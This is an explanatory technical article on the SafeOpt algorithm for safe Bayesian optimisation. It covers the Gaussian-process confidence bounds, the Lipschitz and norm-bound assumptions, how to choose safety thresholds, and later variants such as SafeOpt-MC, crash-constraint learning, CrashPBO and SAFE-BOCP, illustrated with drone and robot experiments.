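# Shortcomings of SafeOpt in safe Bayesian optimisation, and their remedies

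## How SafeOpt works and what it must be told in advance

Bayesian optimisation finds the best settings for a system when each trial takes a lot of time or money and there is no known formula linking the settings to the result. A computer fits a statistical model to the trials so far, uses the model to pick the next setting, and refits the model after each result. Engineers tune controllers and robots this way, often with a few dozen trials.

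Safe Bayesian optimisation requires every setting tried during the search to be harmless. This is stricter than constrained Bayesian optimisation, where only the final answer must satisfy the constraints and a bad trial wastes only time. SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), meets the stricter condition with high probability, provided that the user supplies several facts about the system beforehand. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafeOpt's method for deciding which settings are safe to try is still the most popular.

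### Why ordinary Bayesian optimisation tests harmful settings

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small drone with four rotors. The controller computes a pitch command from the position error and the velocity, with an adjustable gain for each. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and the experimenters scored the trial on tracking error and control effort. They started with both gains at −0.4, which keeps the drone stable but makes it fly badly, and let each gain range from −0.6 to 0.1. That range includes positive gains, which certainly lead to a crash.

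They point out that GP-UCB, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser, would have begun with the gains (0.1, 0.1), and the drone would have become unstable at once. GP-UCB tests the input where the model's estimate plus a multiple of its uncertainty is largest, which makes sense when a failed trial does no harm. It would have chosen (0.1, 0.1) because that corner of the search range is farthest from the one pair of gains already flown, so the uncertainty is greatest there.

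Medical stimulation raises the same problem. Sui and colleagues used data from rats with spinal cord injuries, whose leg muscles respond to electrodes implanted over the spinal cord. Each electrode configuration is a point in four dimensions, and bad configurations set back rehabilitation and are often painful. On a model fitted to 351 stimulations, GP-UCB soon chose a configuration whose response was below the permitted minimum, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the configurations it could safely reach. They also tested both algorithms on film recommendations, with the average rating as the threshold. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* full marks, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which scored above the threshold. GP-UCB began with *Star Wars*, but its fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*,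 which the user had rated below the threshold.

In symbols, there is an unknown function $f$ on a finite set $D$ of inputs. Testing the input $x_t$ returns a noisy value $y_t = f(x_t) + n_t$. The aim is to find an input with a high value of $f$ while keeping

$$f(x_t) \ge h \quad \text{for every test } t,$$

where $h$ is the safety threshold. In the 2015 algorithm the same function measures both performance and safety. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separated the two, so that a robot can maximise speed, say, while a different function tracks its distance from an obstacle. The logic of certifying an input stays the same, and one function is enough to explain it.

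### The model and the assumptions about smoothness

SafeOpt models $f$ with a Gaussian process (GP). For every input, tested or untested, a GP gives a mean $\mu_t(x)$, which is the estimate of $f(x)$ after $t$ tests, and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. Both depend on a kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that states how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. With a prior mean of zero and measurement noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$, the formulas are

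$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^T (K_t + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^T (K_t + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

Here $y_t$ is the list of measurements, $K_t$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of tested inputs, and $k_t(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each tested input.

After a single test, with a prior variance of 1 and negligible noise, the formulas give a mean at $x$ of $\rho$ times the measurement and a variance of $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the kernel value between $x$ and the tested input. At the tested input $\rho$ is 1, so the mean equals the measurement and no uncertainty remains. Far away $\rho$ is close to 0, so the mean and variance stay close to their prior values.

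How far is "far away"? The length scale $\ell$ settles that. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Matérn kernel, a common choice for functions that are smooth but not extremely so:

$$k(x,x') = \kappa^2\,(1+\sqrt{3}\,r)\,e^{-\sqrt{3}\,r}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{distance between } x \text{ and } x'}{\ell}.$$

$\kappa$ is the prior standard deviation, roughly the size of the values one expects. The kernel is $0.78\kappa^2$ at half a length scale, $0.48\kappa^2$ at one and $0.14\kappa^2$ at two. The experimenters set $\ell$ to 0.05 for both gains because they believed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 leads to very different performance. The corner (0.1, 0.1) therefore lies about 14 length scales from the starting gains, so a flight with the starting gains gives practically no information about it.

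The formula for $\sigma_t$ does not contain the measurements. It depends only on where the tests took place, on the kernel and on the noise variance, so by itself it cannot tell anyone how wild the true function is. SafeOpt needs a separate assumption for that, and the assumption concerns the RKHS norm. Every kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a family of functions built from weighted sums of kernel "bumps" centred on different inputs, together with the limits of such sums. If $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x,x_i)$, its norm is

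$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

The user of SafeOpt must supply a norm bound $B$, a number that $\|f\|_k$ does not exceed. The norm grows with both the size and the roughness of the function. For a kernel with $\kappa = 1$, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3. If a bump of height 1 and a bump of height −1 are half a length scale apart, they largely cancel. Their sum never rises above about 0.31, but its norm is 0.66, more than twice that of a single bump of the same height.

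Much simpler to picture is the Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest rate at which $f$ can change:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\, d(x,x'),$$

with $d$ the distance between the inputs. If $L$ is 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the value by at most 0.2. The two assumptions overlap. Many common kernels admit only functions that have some Lipschitz constant, and for the Matérn kernel the slope one should expect depends on the ratio $\kappa/\ell$, as Berkenkamp and colleagues note. SafeOpt nonetheless asks for $L$ separately, because it uses the norm bound and the slope limit at different points of the calculation.

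### One iteration

Each iteration begins with confidence bounds. For every input, the algorithm takes the GP mean and goes $\beta_t$ standard deviations up and down:

$$Q_t(x) = [\,\mu_{t-1}(x) - \beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x),\ \ \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x)\,].$$

The confidence multiplier $\beta_t$ has to be large enough for the true function to stay inside these intervals at all inputs and times, and it grows with $B$. SafeOpt then intersects the new interval with all the earlier ones for the same input. The intersection runs from the lower bound $l_t(x)$ to the upper bound $u_t(x)$, and its width is $w_t(x) = u_t(x) - l_t(x)$. Because of the intersection, a lower bound can rise but never fall, so an input that enters the safe set stays there.

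Next comes the safe set. An untested input $x'$ counts as safe if some input $x$ that is already in the safe set satisfies

$$l_t(x) - L\, d(x,x') \ge h.$$

The value at $x$ is at least $l_t(x)$, and the function can drop by at most $L\,d(x,x')$ between $x$ and $x'$, so $x'$ is safe if $l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x')$ is at least the threshold $h$. At the start, the seed inputs are known only to have values of at least $h$. Their lower bounds therefore equal $h$, which leaves no room for a drop, and the safe set is just the seed. The search must test the seed first, and it can move outward only when measurements have raised a lower bound above $h$.

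Not every safe input deserves a test, and SafeOpt narrows the choice to two groups. The maximisers are the safe inputs that might still be the best:

$$M_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} l_t(x')\}.$$

SafeOpt drops an input from the maximisers if its upper bound lies below the best lower bound found so far, because that input cannot be the optimum. The expanders are the safe inputs whose test might enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt finds them by applying the safety rule with the upper bound in place of the lower one. A safe input $x$ is an expander if $u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$ for at least one $x'$ outside the safe set, since a favourable measurement at $x$ could then add $x'$ to the set. SafeOpt tests the maximiser or expander with the widest interval, adds the result to the GP and repeats the process.

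A one-dimensional example shows how the rules work. Let the inputs be 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, with $h = 0$ and $L = 2$. Tests at 0.5 have given a lower bound of 0.6 on the function's value there. The function cannot fall from 0.6 to 0 over a distance shorter than 0.6/2 = 0.3, so the seven inputs within 0.3 of that point, from 0.2 to 0.8, are safe. Suppose the bounds at three of these inputs are as follows.

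| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Maximiser | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | no | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | yes | yes |

The input 0.3 cannot be the best, since its upper bound of 0.5 is lower than the 0.6 already secured. It is still an expander, because a value of 0.5 there would certify everything within 0.25, including the input 0.1. If the other safe inputs have narrower intervals than 0.8, the algorithm tests 0.8. Only the slope limit justifies this test, since the GP's lower bound at 0.8 is −0.5. If the test narrows the interval there to between 0.4 and 0.8, the new lower bound certifies everything within 0.2, and the safe set then runs from 0.2 to 1.

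The example also shows how heavily SafeOpt depends on $L$. With $L = 4$, the lower bound of 0.6 would have certified only the inputs within 0.15, one grid step on either side. If the user had entered 2 while the true function could fall at a rate of 4, SafeOpt would still have tested 0.8, where the value might have been as low as −0.6.

SafeOpt spends some trials on expanders that cannot be the optimum. To test whether these trials are needed, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with SAFE-UCB, a simpler method that applies GP-UCB's rule inside the same safe set. They drew 100 random functions on a 50 by 50 grid and started from 100 random safe seeds for each. After 100 tests, SafeOpt had come closer to the best reachable value on average. SAFE-UCB sometimes stopped at a local optimum because the inputs at the edge of its safe set had values only just above the threshold, so its rule never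 selected them. The functions matched the model perfectly, so the results support SafeOpt's selection rule but are little guide to how either method performs with a wrong kernel.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The main theorem of the 2015 paper contains two guarantees, which hold jointly with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the user chooses the failure probability $\delta$. The first is that every input tested satisfies $f(x_t) \ge h$. The second is that after a finite number of tests, for which the theorem gives an upper limit, the input with the highest lower bound in the safe set has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best that the algorithm could have reached safely. The user can stop the search when no maximiser or expander has an interval wider than $\varepsilon$.

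The first guarantee covers the whole run. With $\delta = 0.01$, at most one run in a hundred may contain any unsafe test, however many tests the run has. This is the hard safety requirement. The probability is over the measurement noise, since the function is fixed but unknown.

The second promise is weaker than it may sound, and the reason is the reachable safe set. Suppose the algorithm could learn $f$ to within $\varepsilon$ on some set $S$ of safe inputs. The slope limit would then allow it to add

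$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x \in D : f(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in S\}.$$

Repeating this step from the seed until no new inputs are added gives the reachable safe set. Sui and colleagues argue that no algorithm which learns $f$ only to within $\varepsilon$ can establish that an input outside that set is safe, so they measure SafeOpt against the best input inside it. For example, a function of one variable may have two hills separated by a dip below the threshold. If the seed lies on the lower hill, SafeOpt will find the top of that hill, which is a full success by the theorem's standard.

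The theorem has conditions, and all of them must hold:

- The function has Lipschitz constant $L$ or less, and its norm is at most $B$.
- The noise averages to zero whatever has happened before, and its size never exceeds a known limit.
- The seed contains at least one input, and every input in it is safe.
- The confidence multiplier follows a set formula, which for a bound $B$ on the norm itself reads $\beta_t = \sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)}$.

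In the formula, $\gamma_t$ is the largest amount of information that $t$ measurements could yield about the function, and it depends on the kernel. In most applications, practitioners replace the whole expression with a constant such as 2.

The proof of safety assumes that the true function stays inside the confidence intervals, which makes every lower bound correct, and that $L$ is also correct. Under these assumptions, the safety rule admits only safe inputs. The theorem provides no other safeguard, so a wrong bound at just one input in the safe set can let in an unsafe input.

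### What the user has to supply

A hard safety requirement applies from the first test, so the user can't adjust the algorithm in a trial period. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress that the user must fix every safety-relevant number before the run, and that the search must also make progress with these numbers. The following table lists the required inputs, what Berkenkamp and colleagues supplied for the drone, and the weakness each input introduces.

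| Input | In the drone experiment | Weakness it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety threshold $h$ | a score of 0, on a scale set relative to 95% of the initial controller's cost | The guarantee covers only the quantity and the number that the user chose, so a harm that leaves the score above $h$ passes as safe. |
| Safe seed $S_0$ | the gains (−0.4, −0.4) | The search cannot find a better safe region that is cut off from the seed. |
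| Kernel and length scale | Matérn kernel, length scale 0.05 for both gains | Too long a length scale makes the bounds too narrow at untested inputs, and unsafe ones can pass. |
| Norm bound $B$ | none (a constant multiplier of 2 instead) | Engineers have no practical way to work out $B$, and a value that is too small voids the guarantee. |
| Noise level | a standard deviation of 10% of the initial controller's performance | If the true noise is larger than the stated level, one lucky measurement can lift a lower bound too high. |
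| Lipschitz constant $L$ | none | Too small a value certifies unsafe inputs, and too large a value brings the search almost to a halt. |
| Finite grid $D$ | 10,000 combinations of the two gains | The number of grid points multiplies with every further input, which limits the method to a few inputs. |

Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that the threshold must be below the performance of the seed, their initial controller, because otherwise the algorithm could never classify a neighbouring setting as safe. In the one-dimensional example, the lower bound at the seed would be 0, which certifies no setting beyond the seed itself. Anyone starting from a barely acceptable setting therefore has to accept a threshold somewhat below its performance or find a better start.

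Seeds are usually easy to find. In robotics, simulation or experience often provides a setting that is safe but performs poorly. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes mobile-network antennas, takes safe settings from current deployments and from similar earlier tuning problems.

The norm bound is the hardest input to supply. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical characterisations of the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge about a system into a numerical upper limit. An engineer may know the most a reactor's temperature can change per unit of flow, but nobody has a comparable feeling for the norm of a function relative to a Matérn kernel, so it is hard even to judge which value of $B$ would be cautious. Newer algorithms of the same family still require the bound. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent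 systems* (2025) lists much the same required inputs as SafeOpt, including safe initial parameters, a kernel, the norm bound and the threshold.

A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret, but someone still has to find its value. In their experiment with random functions, Sui and colleagues estimated $L$ from the slopes of other functions drawn from the same GP. That works only if one knows the process that generated the function. Estimating $L$ from the real system is circular, as Fiedler and colleagues remark, because the estimate requires tests that must already be safe.

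The 2015 theorem assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed size. Later analyses also allow sub-Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are no more frequent than those of a suitable normal distribution. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) points out that the confidence intervals used by SafeOpt-type methods still assume noise of the same strength at every input. This assumption fails for a drone that flies smoothly with one set of gains and jitters with another.

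SafeOpt has to evaluate bounds across the whole grid in each iteration, and each added parameter multiplies the grid's size. At 100 values per gain, the drone's two gains make 10,000 combinations, three would make a million, and four a hundred million. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), which develops a method for reinforcement learning, describes safe Bayesian optimisation as limited to a few parameters.

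### The variant without a Lipschitz constant

The drone experiment did not use the 2015 algorithm exactly as Sui and colleagues had stated it. Berkenkamp and colleagues regarded $L$ as one more number to tune and removed it. In their variant an input is safe if its own lower bound reaches the threshold. The 2016 version adds the seed, so that the safe set is never empty:

$$S_t = S_0 \cup \{x \in D : l_t(x) \ge h\}.$$

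The original paper already contained this idea. Sui and colleagues mention that one can certify an input through either the slope rule or its own lower bound, and they prove a weaker version of their theorem for this combination. They add that in practice one can set $L$ to infinity, which switches off the slope rule so that inputs are certified by the GP bounds alone.

Without $L$, the algorithm needs a new test for expanders. For each candidate $x$, it adds an imaginary, noise-free measurement equal to the upper bound $u_t(x)$ and recomputes the GP. If at least one further input would then have a lower bound above the threshold, $x$ is an expander. This is slow because the GP must be recomputed for every candidate. Berkenkamp and colleagues sped it up by checking only inputs with wider intervals than the most uncertain maximiser, in order of decreasing width, and stopping at the first expander.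 This does not change which input is chosen, because the algorithm always picks the maximiser or expander with the widest interval.

Berkenkamp and colleagues proved in 2016 that if the norm bound is correct and the multiplier follows from it, all of the variant's tests are safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. They concede that the second guarantee, that the algorithm explores the whole reachable safe set, is difficult to prove for the variant. They also dropped the intersection of successive intervals, so a lower bound can fall after a surprising measurement, and an input can leave the safe set.

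Safety in this variant therefore depends entirely on the kernel and the multiplier. Consider again a single test with negligible noise, a Matérn kernel with $\kappa = 1$ and a threshold of 0, and suppose the measurement is 1. The variant certifies every input within about 0.32 length scales of the tested one if the multiplier is 2, and within about 0.21 if it is 3. Doubling the length scale doubles the certified distance in either case, whether or not the real function is that smooth. In the example with the three inputs, the variant would have certified 0.5 and rejected both 0.3 and 0.8, because their own lower bounds are negative. But where the user has set $L$ very high, the variant is often less cautious than the slope rule, because the GP bounds certify inputs farther from the tested one.

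Researchers disagree about which assumption a user can judge better. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that the kernel already encodes smoothness and is more intuitive to specify than a separate Lipschitz constant. Fiedler and colleagues argue that the algorithm should use a limit on the slope if one is known, so they leave the variant out of their study. Their argument seems stronger where engineers know a maximum rate of change, but where they do not, a guessed $L$ adds another possible source of error.

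Later work has largely followed Berkenkamp and colleagues, especially in robotics. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) computes its confidence bounds in a new way but defines the safe set only by comparing each lower bound with its threshold. The 2025 work on scenario programming also certifies safety from the confidence bounds, and for its expanders it replaces $L\,d(x,x')$ with the RKHS norm times a distance computed from the kernel. This is valid because a function's values at two inputs can never differ by more than that product. However, the norm bound, which is the number users are least able to supply, must then also replace the Lipschitz constant.

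## Deciding what counts as unsafe and how often it may happen

SafeOpt certifies an input by comparing a lower bound on its safety value with a threshold. The user therefore has to define safety as a limit on a quantity that every test measures. For a robot, the quantity might be its smallest distance to an obstacle during a trial, and for a patient, it might be the change in blood pressure. A harm that appears weeks after the trial, or that no sensor records, cannot affect the safe set.

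### Where to put the threshold

Which inputs are certified as safe depends heavily on the threshold $h$, as the one-dimensional example from the previous section shows. The inputs are 0, 0.1, ..., 1, the slope limit $L$ is 2, and tests at 0.5 have given a lower bound of 0.6 on the value there. The slope rule then certifies every input within $(0.6-h)/2$ of 0.5.

| Threshold $h$ | Certified distance | Certified inputs |
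|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.5 | all eleven |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | only 0.5 |
| 0.7 | none | none |

With a threshold of 0.6, the measurements certify only the input 0.5 as safe. More tests there may raise the lower bound, but not above the true value, so if the true value is about 0.6, the search cannot expand to other inputs. With a threshold of 0.7, the measurements do not certify even the starting point.

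A threshold that is too low causes a worse problem, because it can't be detected during the run. With a threshold of −0.4, the rule certifies the inputs 0 and 1, where the value may be as low as −0.4. If real harm begins at −0.1, SafeOpt can test harmful inputs even though every condition of its theorem holds. A reading of −0.3 would not correct the mistake, because it would count as safe.

The threshold has a similar effect on the variant without a Lipschitz constant. Suppose this variant has a single measurement of 1 with negligible noise, a Matérn kernel with a prior standard deviation of 1, and a confidence multiplier of 2. It certifies inputs within 0.15 length scales of the tested one if $h$ is 0.5, within 0.32 if $h$ is 0, and within 0.52 if $h$ is −0.5. If $h$ is −2, it certifies the whole search range before the first test, because the lower bound at every untested input is the prior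 mean of 0 minus two standard deviations, which is −2. Anyone who uses this variant with a lenient threshold should first check whether this happens.

The best source for the safety threshold is a known physical limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues had no such limit for their first drone experiment, so they set the threshold relative to the initial controller's performance, to exclude gains that perform significantly worse. None of the 30 flights performed below that threshold. Setting the threshold this way is convenient because the initial controller automatically meets it, but it only protects against getting worse and doesn't identify the point at which the drone becomes unstable.

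### True values and noisy readings

SafeOpt's guarantee concerns the true value $f(x)$, but the user sees only noisy readings of it. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. An input with a true value of 0.05 is safe, but 31% of its readings will be negative, and an unsafe input with a true value of −0.05 will give positive readings just as often. The user therefore can't tell whether a run kept the guarantee just by checking whether any readings fell below the threshold.

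Noise can come from sources other than the instruments. In the drone experiment, the cameras measured position accurately, and most of the noise came from small differences in where the drone started. With this kind of noise, a bad reading means the flight itself went badly. The true value is then the average over flights with the same gains, and the guarantee is that this average stays above the threshold.

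Someone who needs nearly every flight to stay above the limit has to raise the threshold. With the noise just described, 99% of flights at a given setting stay above 0 only if the true value is at least 0.23. Raising the threshold shrinks the safe set, as in the table above. Fiedler and colleagues' LoSBO algorithm instead builds a noise margin into the certification rule.

### Separate limits for safety and performance

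The 2015 algorithm judges performance and safety by one function, so it can classify dangerous robot controllers as safe and harmless ones as unsafe. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the example of high-gain controllers, which react strongly to small errors. They may follow a path with a low average error and still overshoot or exceed the permitted control input. Conversely, a threshold on performance would exclude a sluggish controller that performs badly but harms nothing, even if the search had to pass through such settings to reach better ones.

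SafeOpt-MC, the 2016 version of the algorithm for multiple constraints, has a performance function $f$ and any number of safety functions $g_1, \dots, g_q$. Each safety function has a threshold of 0, which is no restriction, since one can shift any limit. "At most 100 amperes", for instance, becomes $g(x) = 100 - \text{current}$. Every test returns a reading of $f$ and of each $g_i$, and a GP provides bounds for all of them. Without a Lipschitz constant, the safe set is

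$$S_t = S_0 \cup \{x \in D : l_t^i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i = 1,\dots,q\},$$

where $l_t^i(x)$ is the lower bound on $g_i(x)$. An input with lower bounds of 0.3 for obstacle distance and −0.1 for current stays out, however well the model expects it to perform. An input with 0.1 for both gets in, however badly it may perform.

The bounds on $f$ determine the maximisers, and the bounds on the safety functions determine the expanders. SafeOpt-MC then tests the candidate with the widest interval for any of the functions. Widths in different units, such as metres and amperes, are not comparable, so Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest dividing each width by the prior standard deviation of its function.

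They tried separate constraints on the same drone with a more sophisticated controller, tuning its time constant and damping ratio to minimise the position error during a one-metre move. With the safety constraints, the algorithm expanded the safe region until any further expansion would have violated them. Without the constraints, it explored a larger region and eventually tested an unsafe setting. The result supports separating safety constraints from performance, because the performance measurements alone did not stop the search before it reached an unsafe setting.

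Each added constraint also makes more work for the user, who needs a kernel and a noise level for every function, and a seed that satisfies all the limits. The theoretical number of tests grows too, because the confidence bounds must hold jointly for all the functions.

### When nobody knows the threshold

An engineer may know which quantity leads to failure without knowing the value at which failure begins. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, for the harder case where a failed trial returns no measurement. Their method learns the threshold from failures, and is meant for failures that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

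They write the constraint as an upper limit, so that an input $x$ is safe if $g(x) \le c$, with $c$ unknown. A success gives a reading of $g(x)$ and shows that $g(x)$ is below $c$. A failure shows only that $g(x)$ is above $c$. The model treats $c$ as one more parameter and chooses it together with the kernel parameters $\theta$:

$$\hat c, \hat\theta = \arg\max_{c > y_{\max},\ \theta}\ \big[\log Z(c,\theta) + \log p(c) + \log p(\theta)\big].$$

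$Z(c,\theta)$ measures how well a threshold and kernel account for all the successes and failures so far. $p(c)$ and $p(\theta)$ are prior distributions. The threshold must exceed $y_{\max}$, the highest reading from any successful trial.

Learning the threshold requires failures. Successes only push the estimate up, since any sufficiently high threshold is compatible with them. Suppose a robot has succeeded at currents of up to 104 amperes. The limit could be 105 or 500, and only the prior distribution makes 500 less plausible. The robot then fails at a setting where the model had predicted 110 amperes, with a standard deviation of 5. A failure there had a probability of 34% if the limit is 112, but only 2% if it is 120. The failure therefore makes 112 about fifteen times as plausible relative to 120 as it was before.

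The rule for choosing the next trial also allows failures, because it multiplies the improvement expected from an input by the probability that the input is safe. An expected improvement of 10 centimetres with a 50% chance of being safe scores 5, while 4 centimetres with a 99% chance scores 3.96, so the rule picks the riskier input. SafeOpt would exclude that input however large its expected improvement.

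Marco and colleagues compared the method with several others on simulated problems in which half of the search space was unsafe. They repeated each 100-trial run 100 times. The table shows the average percentage of safe trials.

| Method | Knows the threshold? | 2 inputs | 6 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco and colleagues | no | 79% | 69% | 78% |
| Ordinary optimiser with a high fixed penalty for failures | no | 70% | 65% | 53% |
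| Constrained Bayesian optimisation | yes | 75% | 48% | 93% |
| SafeOpt | yes | 100% | not run | not run |

The estimated threshold came within about 5% of the constraint's total range. With two inputs, searching the whole range without a known threshold led to about 20 failures in 100 trials. SafeOpt had none, but it never left the region where it started and so missed better regions elsewhere. It scaled too poorly to give results with six or ten inputs.

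They also ran the method on Solo, a light four-legged robot that was learning to jump as high as possible. High jumps draw high currents, and too much current makes the voltage drop, which shuts down all the motors mid-jump. The constraint was on the sum of the peak currents in the eight motors. In 50 trials with four controller gains, the robot reached 0.78 metres, against 0.65 metres after manual tuning in earlier work. At least ten trials failed. The best jump drew about 104 amperes, and the model's estimate of the limit was 112.34 amperes.

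Most of the high jumps came between trials 12 and 34, mixed in with the failures, so a cautious guess at the limit might have ruled out the best settings. Marco and colleagues propose storing the learned limit for later safety mechanisms. It could serve as the threshold in a later SafeOpt run, but only with a margin. The highest current recorded in a successful jump is a safer choice, because the estimate always lies above it and no successful jump has shown that the currents in between are safe. In the simulations, too, the average estimate was slightly above the true limit, so using it as the threshold could allow unsafe currents.

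### When people judge the outcome

Some outcomes are easier to judge than to measure. For example, a user can feel which of two exoskeleton settings is more comfortable without being able to put a number on either. SafeOpt can in principle use ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5, by comparing them with a threshold, as in the film experiment. But comparisons alone cannot show whether either outcome was above a fixed limit, because "A was better than B" remains true if one adds 10 to the value of both.

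In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) ask the user which of each pair of trials was better, and also let the user report that a trial crashed. A crash can be a physical failure or an outcome that the user strongly rejects. Their method, CrashPBO, ranks every crashed trial below every successful one by adding artificial comparisons to the data. If six trials have succeeded and the next one crashes, CrashPBO adds six comparisons, one against each success, and the crashed trial loses them all. The model then predicts low values near the crash, and the search tends to avoid that area.

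CrashPBO needs one acceptable trial in the first pair, but no threshold, Lipschitz constant or separate model of safety. It gives no safety guarantee, because it has to cause some crashes to learn where they happen.

On synthetic functions with half of the search space unsafe, the crash reports reduced crashes from 0.30 to 0.11 per trial, or 63%, when the user compared each new trial with the best one so far. Performance was about the same. When the user compared two new trials each time, crashes fell by only a third, from 0.18 to 0.12 per trial.

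How SafeOpt compared with CrashPBO depended on whether SafeOpt had the right model. With the correct kernel settings, SafeOpt crashed rarely but explored so little that it did no better than random search. On standard test functions, where its settings were only rules of thumb, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO. That result is evidence against SafeOpt as people commonly run it, with a constant multiplier of 2, but does not contradict its theorem.

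Menn and colleagues then tuned three robots. Three people each tuned the backflip of a small quadcopter in 15 trials, with two or three crashes each. One ended up with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. On a pendulum that has to swing itself upright, 4 of 20 attempts failed with CrashPBO, against 8 without crash reports and 9 with random search. With a weight added to the pendulum, the figures were 6, 8 and 12. These are single runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. On a one-wheeled robot that had to cross a ramp, the user reported three "crashes" because the robot turned too slowly, so the term can cover more than physical crashes.

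C-GLISp, which Menn and colleagues mention as a method for similar settings, also combines preferences with judgements of what is acceptable. It lets the user say whether a trial was satisfactory and fits a separate constraint function to the answers.

### Allowing a fixed share of failures

Crash-based methods give up hard safety without limiting the number of failures. SAFE-BOCP, introduced in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023), lets the user choose a tolerated violation rate $\alpha$, the share of tests in a run that may be unsafe. It keeps to that rate whatever the unknown function looks like, without needing a norm bound or a correct kernel.

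With a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.01, SafeOpt allows one run in a hundred to contain one or more unsafe tests, whereas SAFE-BOCP limits the fraction of unsafe tests to $\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ it allows up to ten in every run of 100 tests.

SAFE-BOCP uses SafeOpt's rules for choosing tests but adjusts the confidence multiplier $\beta$ after each result, an idea from online conformal prediction, a technique that corrects a model's uncertainty intervals according to how often they have been wrong. The algorithm keeps a running score $\Delta$, the excess violation rate. After test $t$ it sets $\text{err}_t$ to 1 if the test was unsafe and to 0 if it was safe, and updates

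$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha_{\text{algo}}), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\text{clip}(\Delta_{t+1}) + 1}{2}\right).$$

The update rate $\eta$ determines how strongly each result counts. $F^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The score works like a confidence level. A score of 0.95 gives a multiplier of 1.96, as in a 95% interval. A score of 1 or more gives an infinite multiplier, so the lower bounds rule out everything except the seed, which is assumed safe.

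The internal target $\alpha_{\text{algo}}$ is somewhat stricter than the rate the user chose, to allow for the last failure before the multiplier becomes infinite. For a run of $T$ tests it is

$$\alpha_{\text{algo}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha - 1 - \frac{1-\Delta_1}{\eta}\right).$$

For example, with 100 tests, a tolerated rate of 10%, an update rate of 0.2 and a starting score of 0.7, the internal target is 7.5/99, or about 0.076. A safe test lowers the score by 0.015 and an unsafe one raises it by 0.185. Three updates might go as follows.

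| Test | Result | Score $\Delta$ afterwards | Multiplier $\beta$ for the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0.700 | 1.04 |
| 1 | safe | 0.685 | 1.00 |
| 2 | unsafe | 0.870 | 1.51 |
| 3 | unsafe | 1.055 | infinite |

After the second failure, the algorithm must return to the seed. Each test there lowers the score by 0.015, so four tests bring it below 1. The multiplier is then 2.74, which makes the algorithm much more cautious than at the start. The multiplier falls slowly as further tests succeed.

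The proof follows the same reasoning. A failure can happen only while the score is below 1, so the score can never rise much above 1. The score is a running count of failures minus the permitted number, so limiting the score also limits the failures. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the function, but it does require a seed that is actually safe and readings that show without error whether a test was safe.

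When readings are noisy, Zhang and colleagues count a test as a failure unless its reading exceeds the threshold by a margin. They derive the margin from a known limit on how often large errors occur, or from a sample of the noise. In their experiment with 25 tests and a reliability of 90%, the margin for normally distributed noise is about 2.6 standard deviations. The violation rate then stays within $\alpha$ with a probability of at least 90%. But the margin also applies to the seed, so if the seed's value is only just above the threshold, most of its readings count as failures, the score keeps rising, and the search may never leave the seed again.

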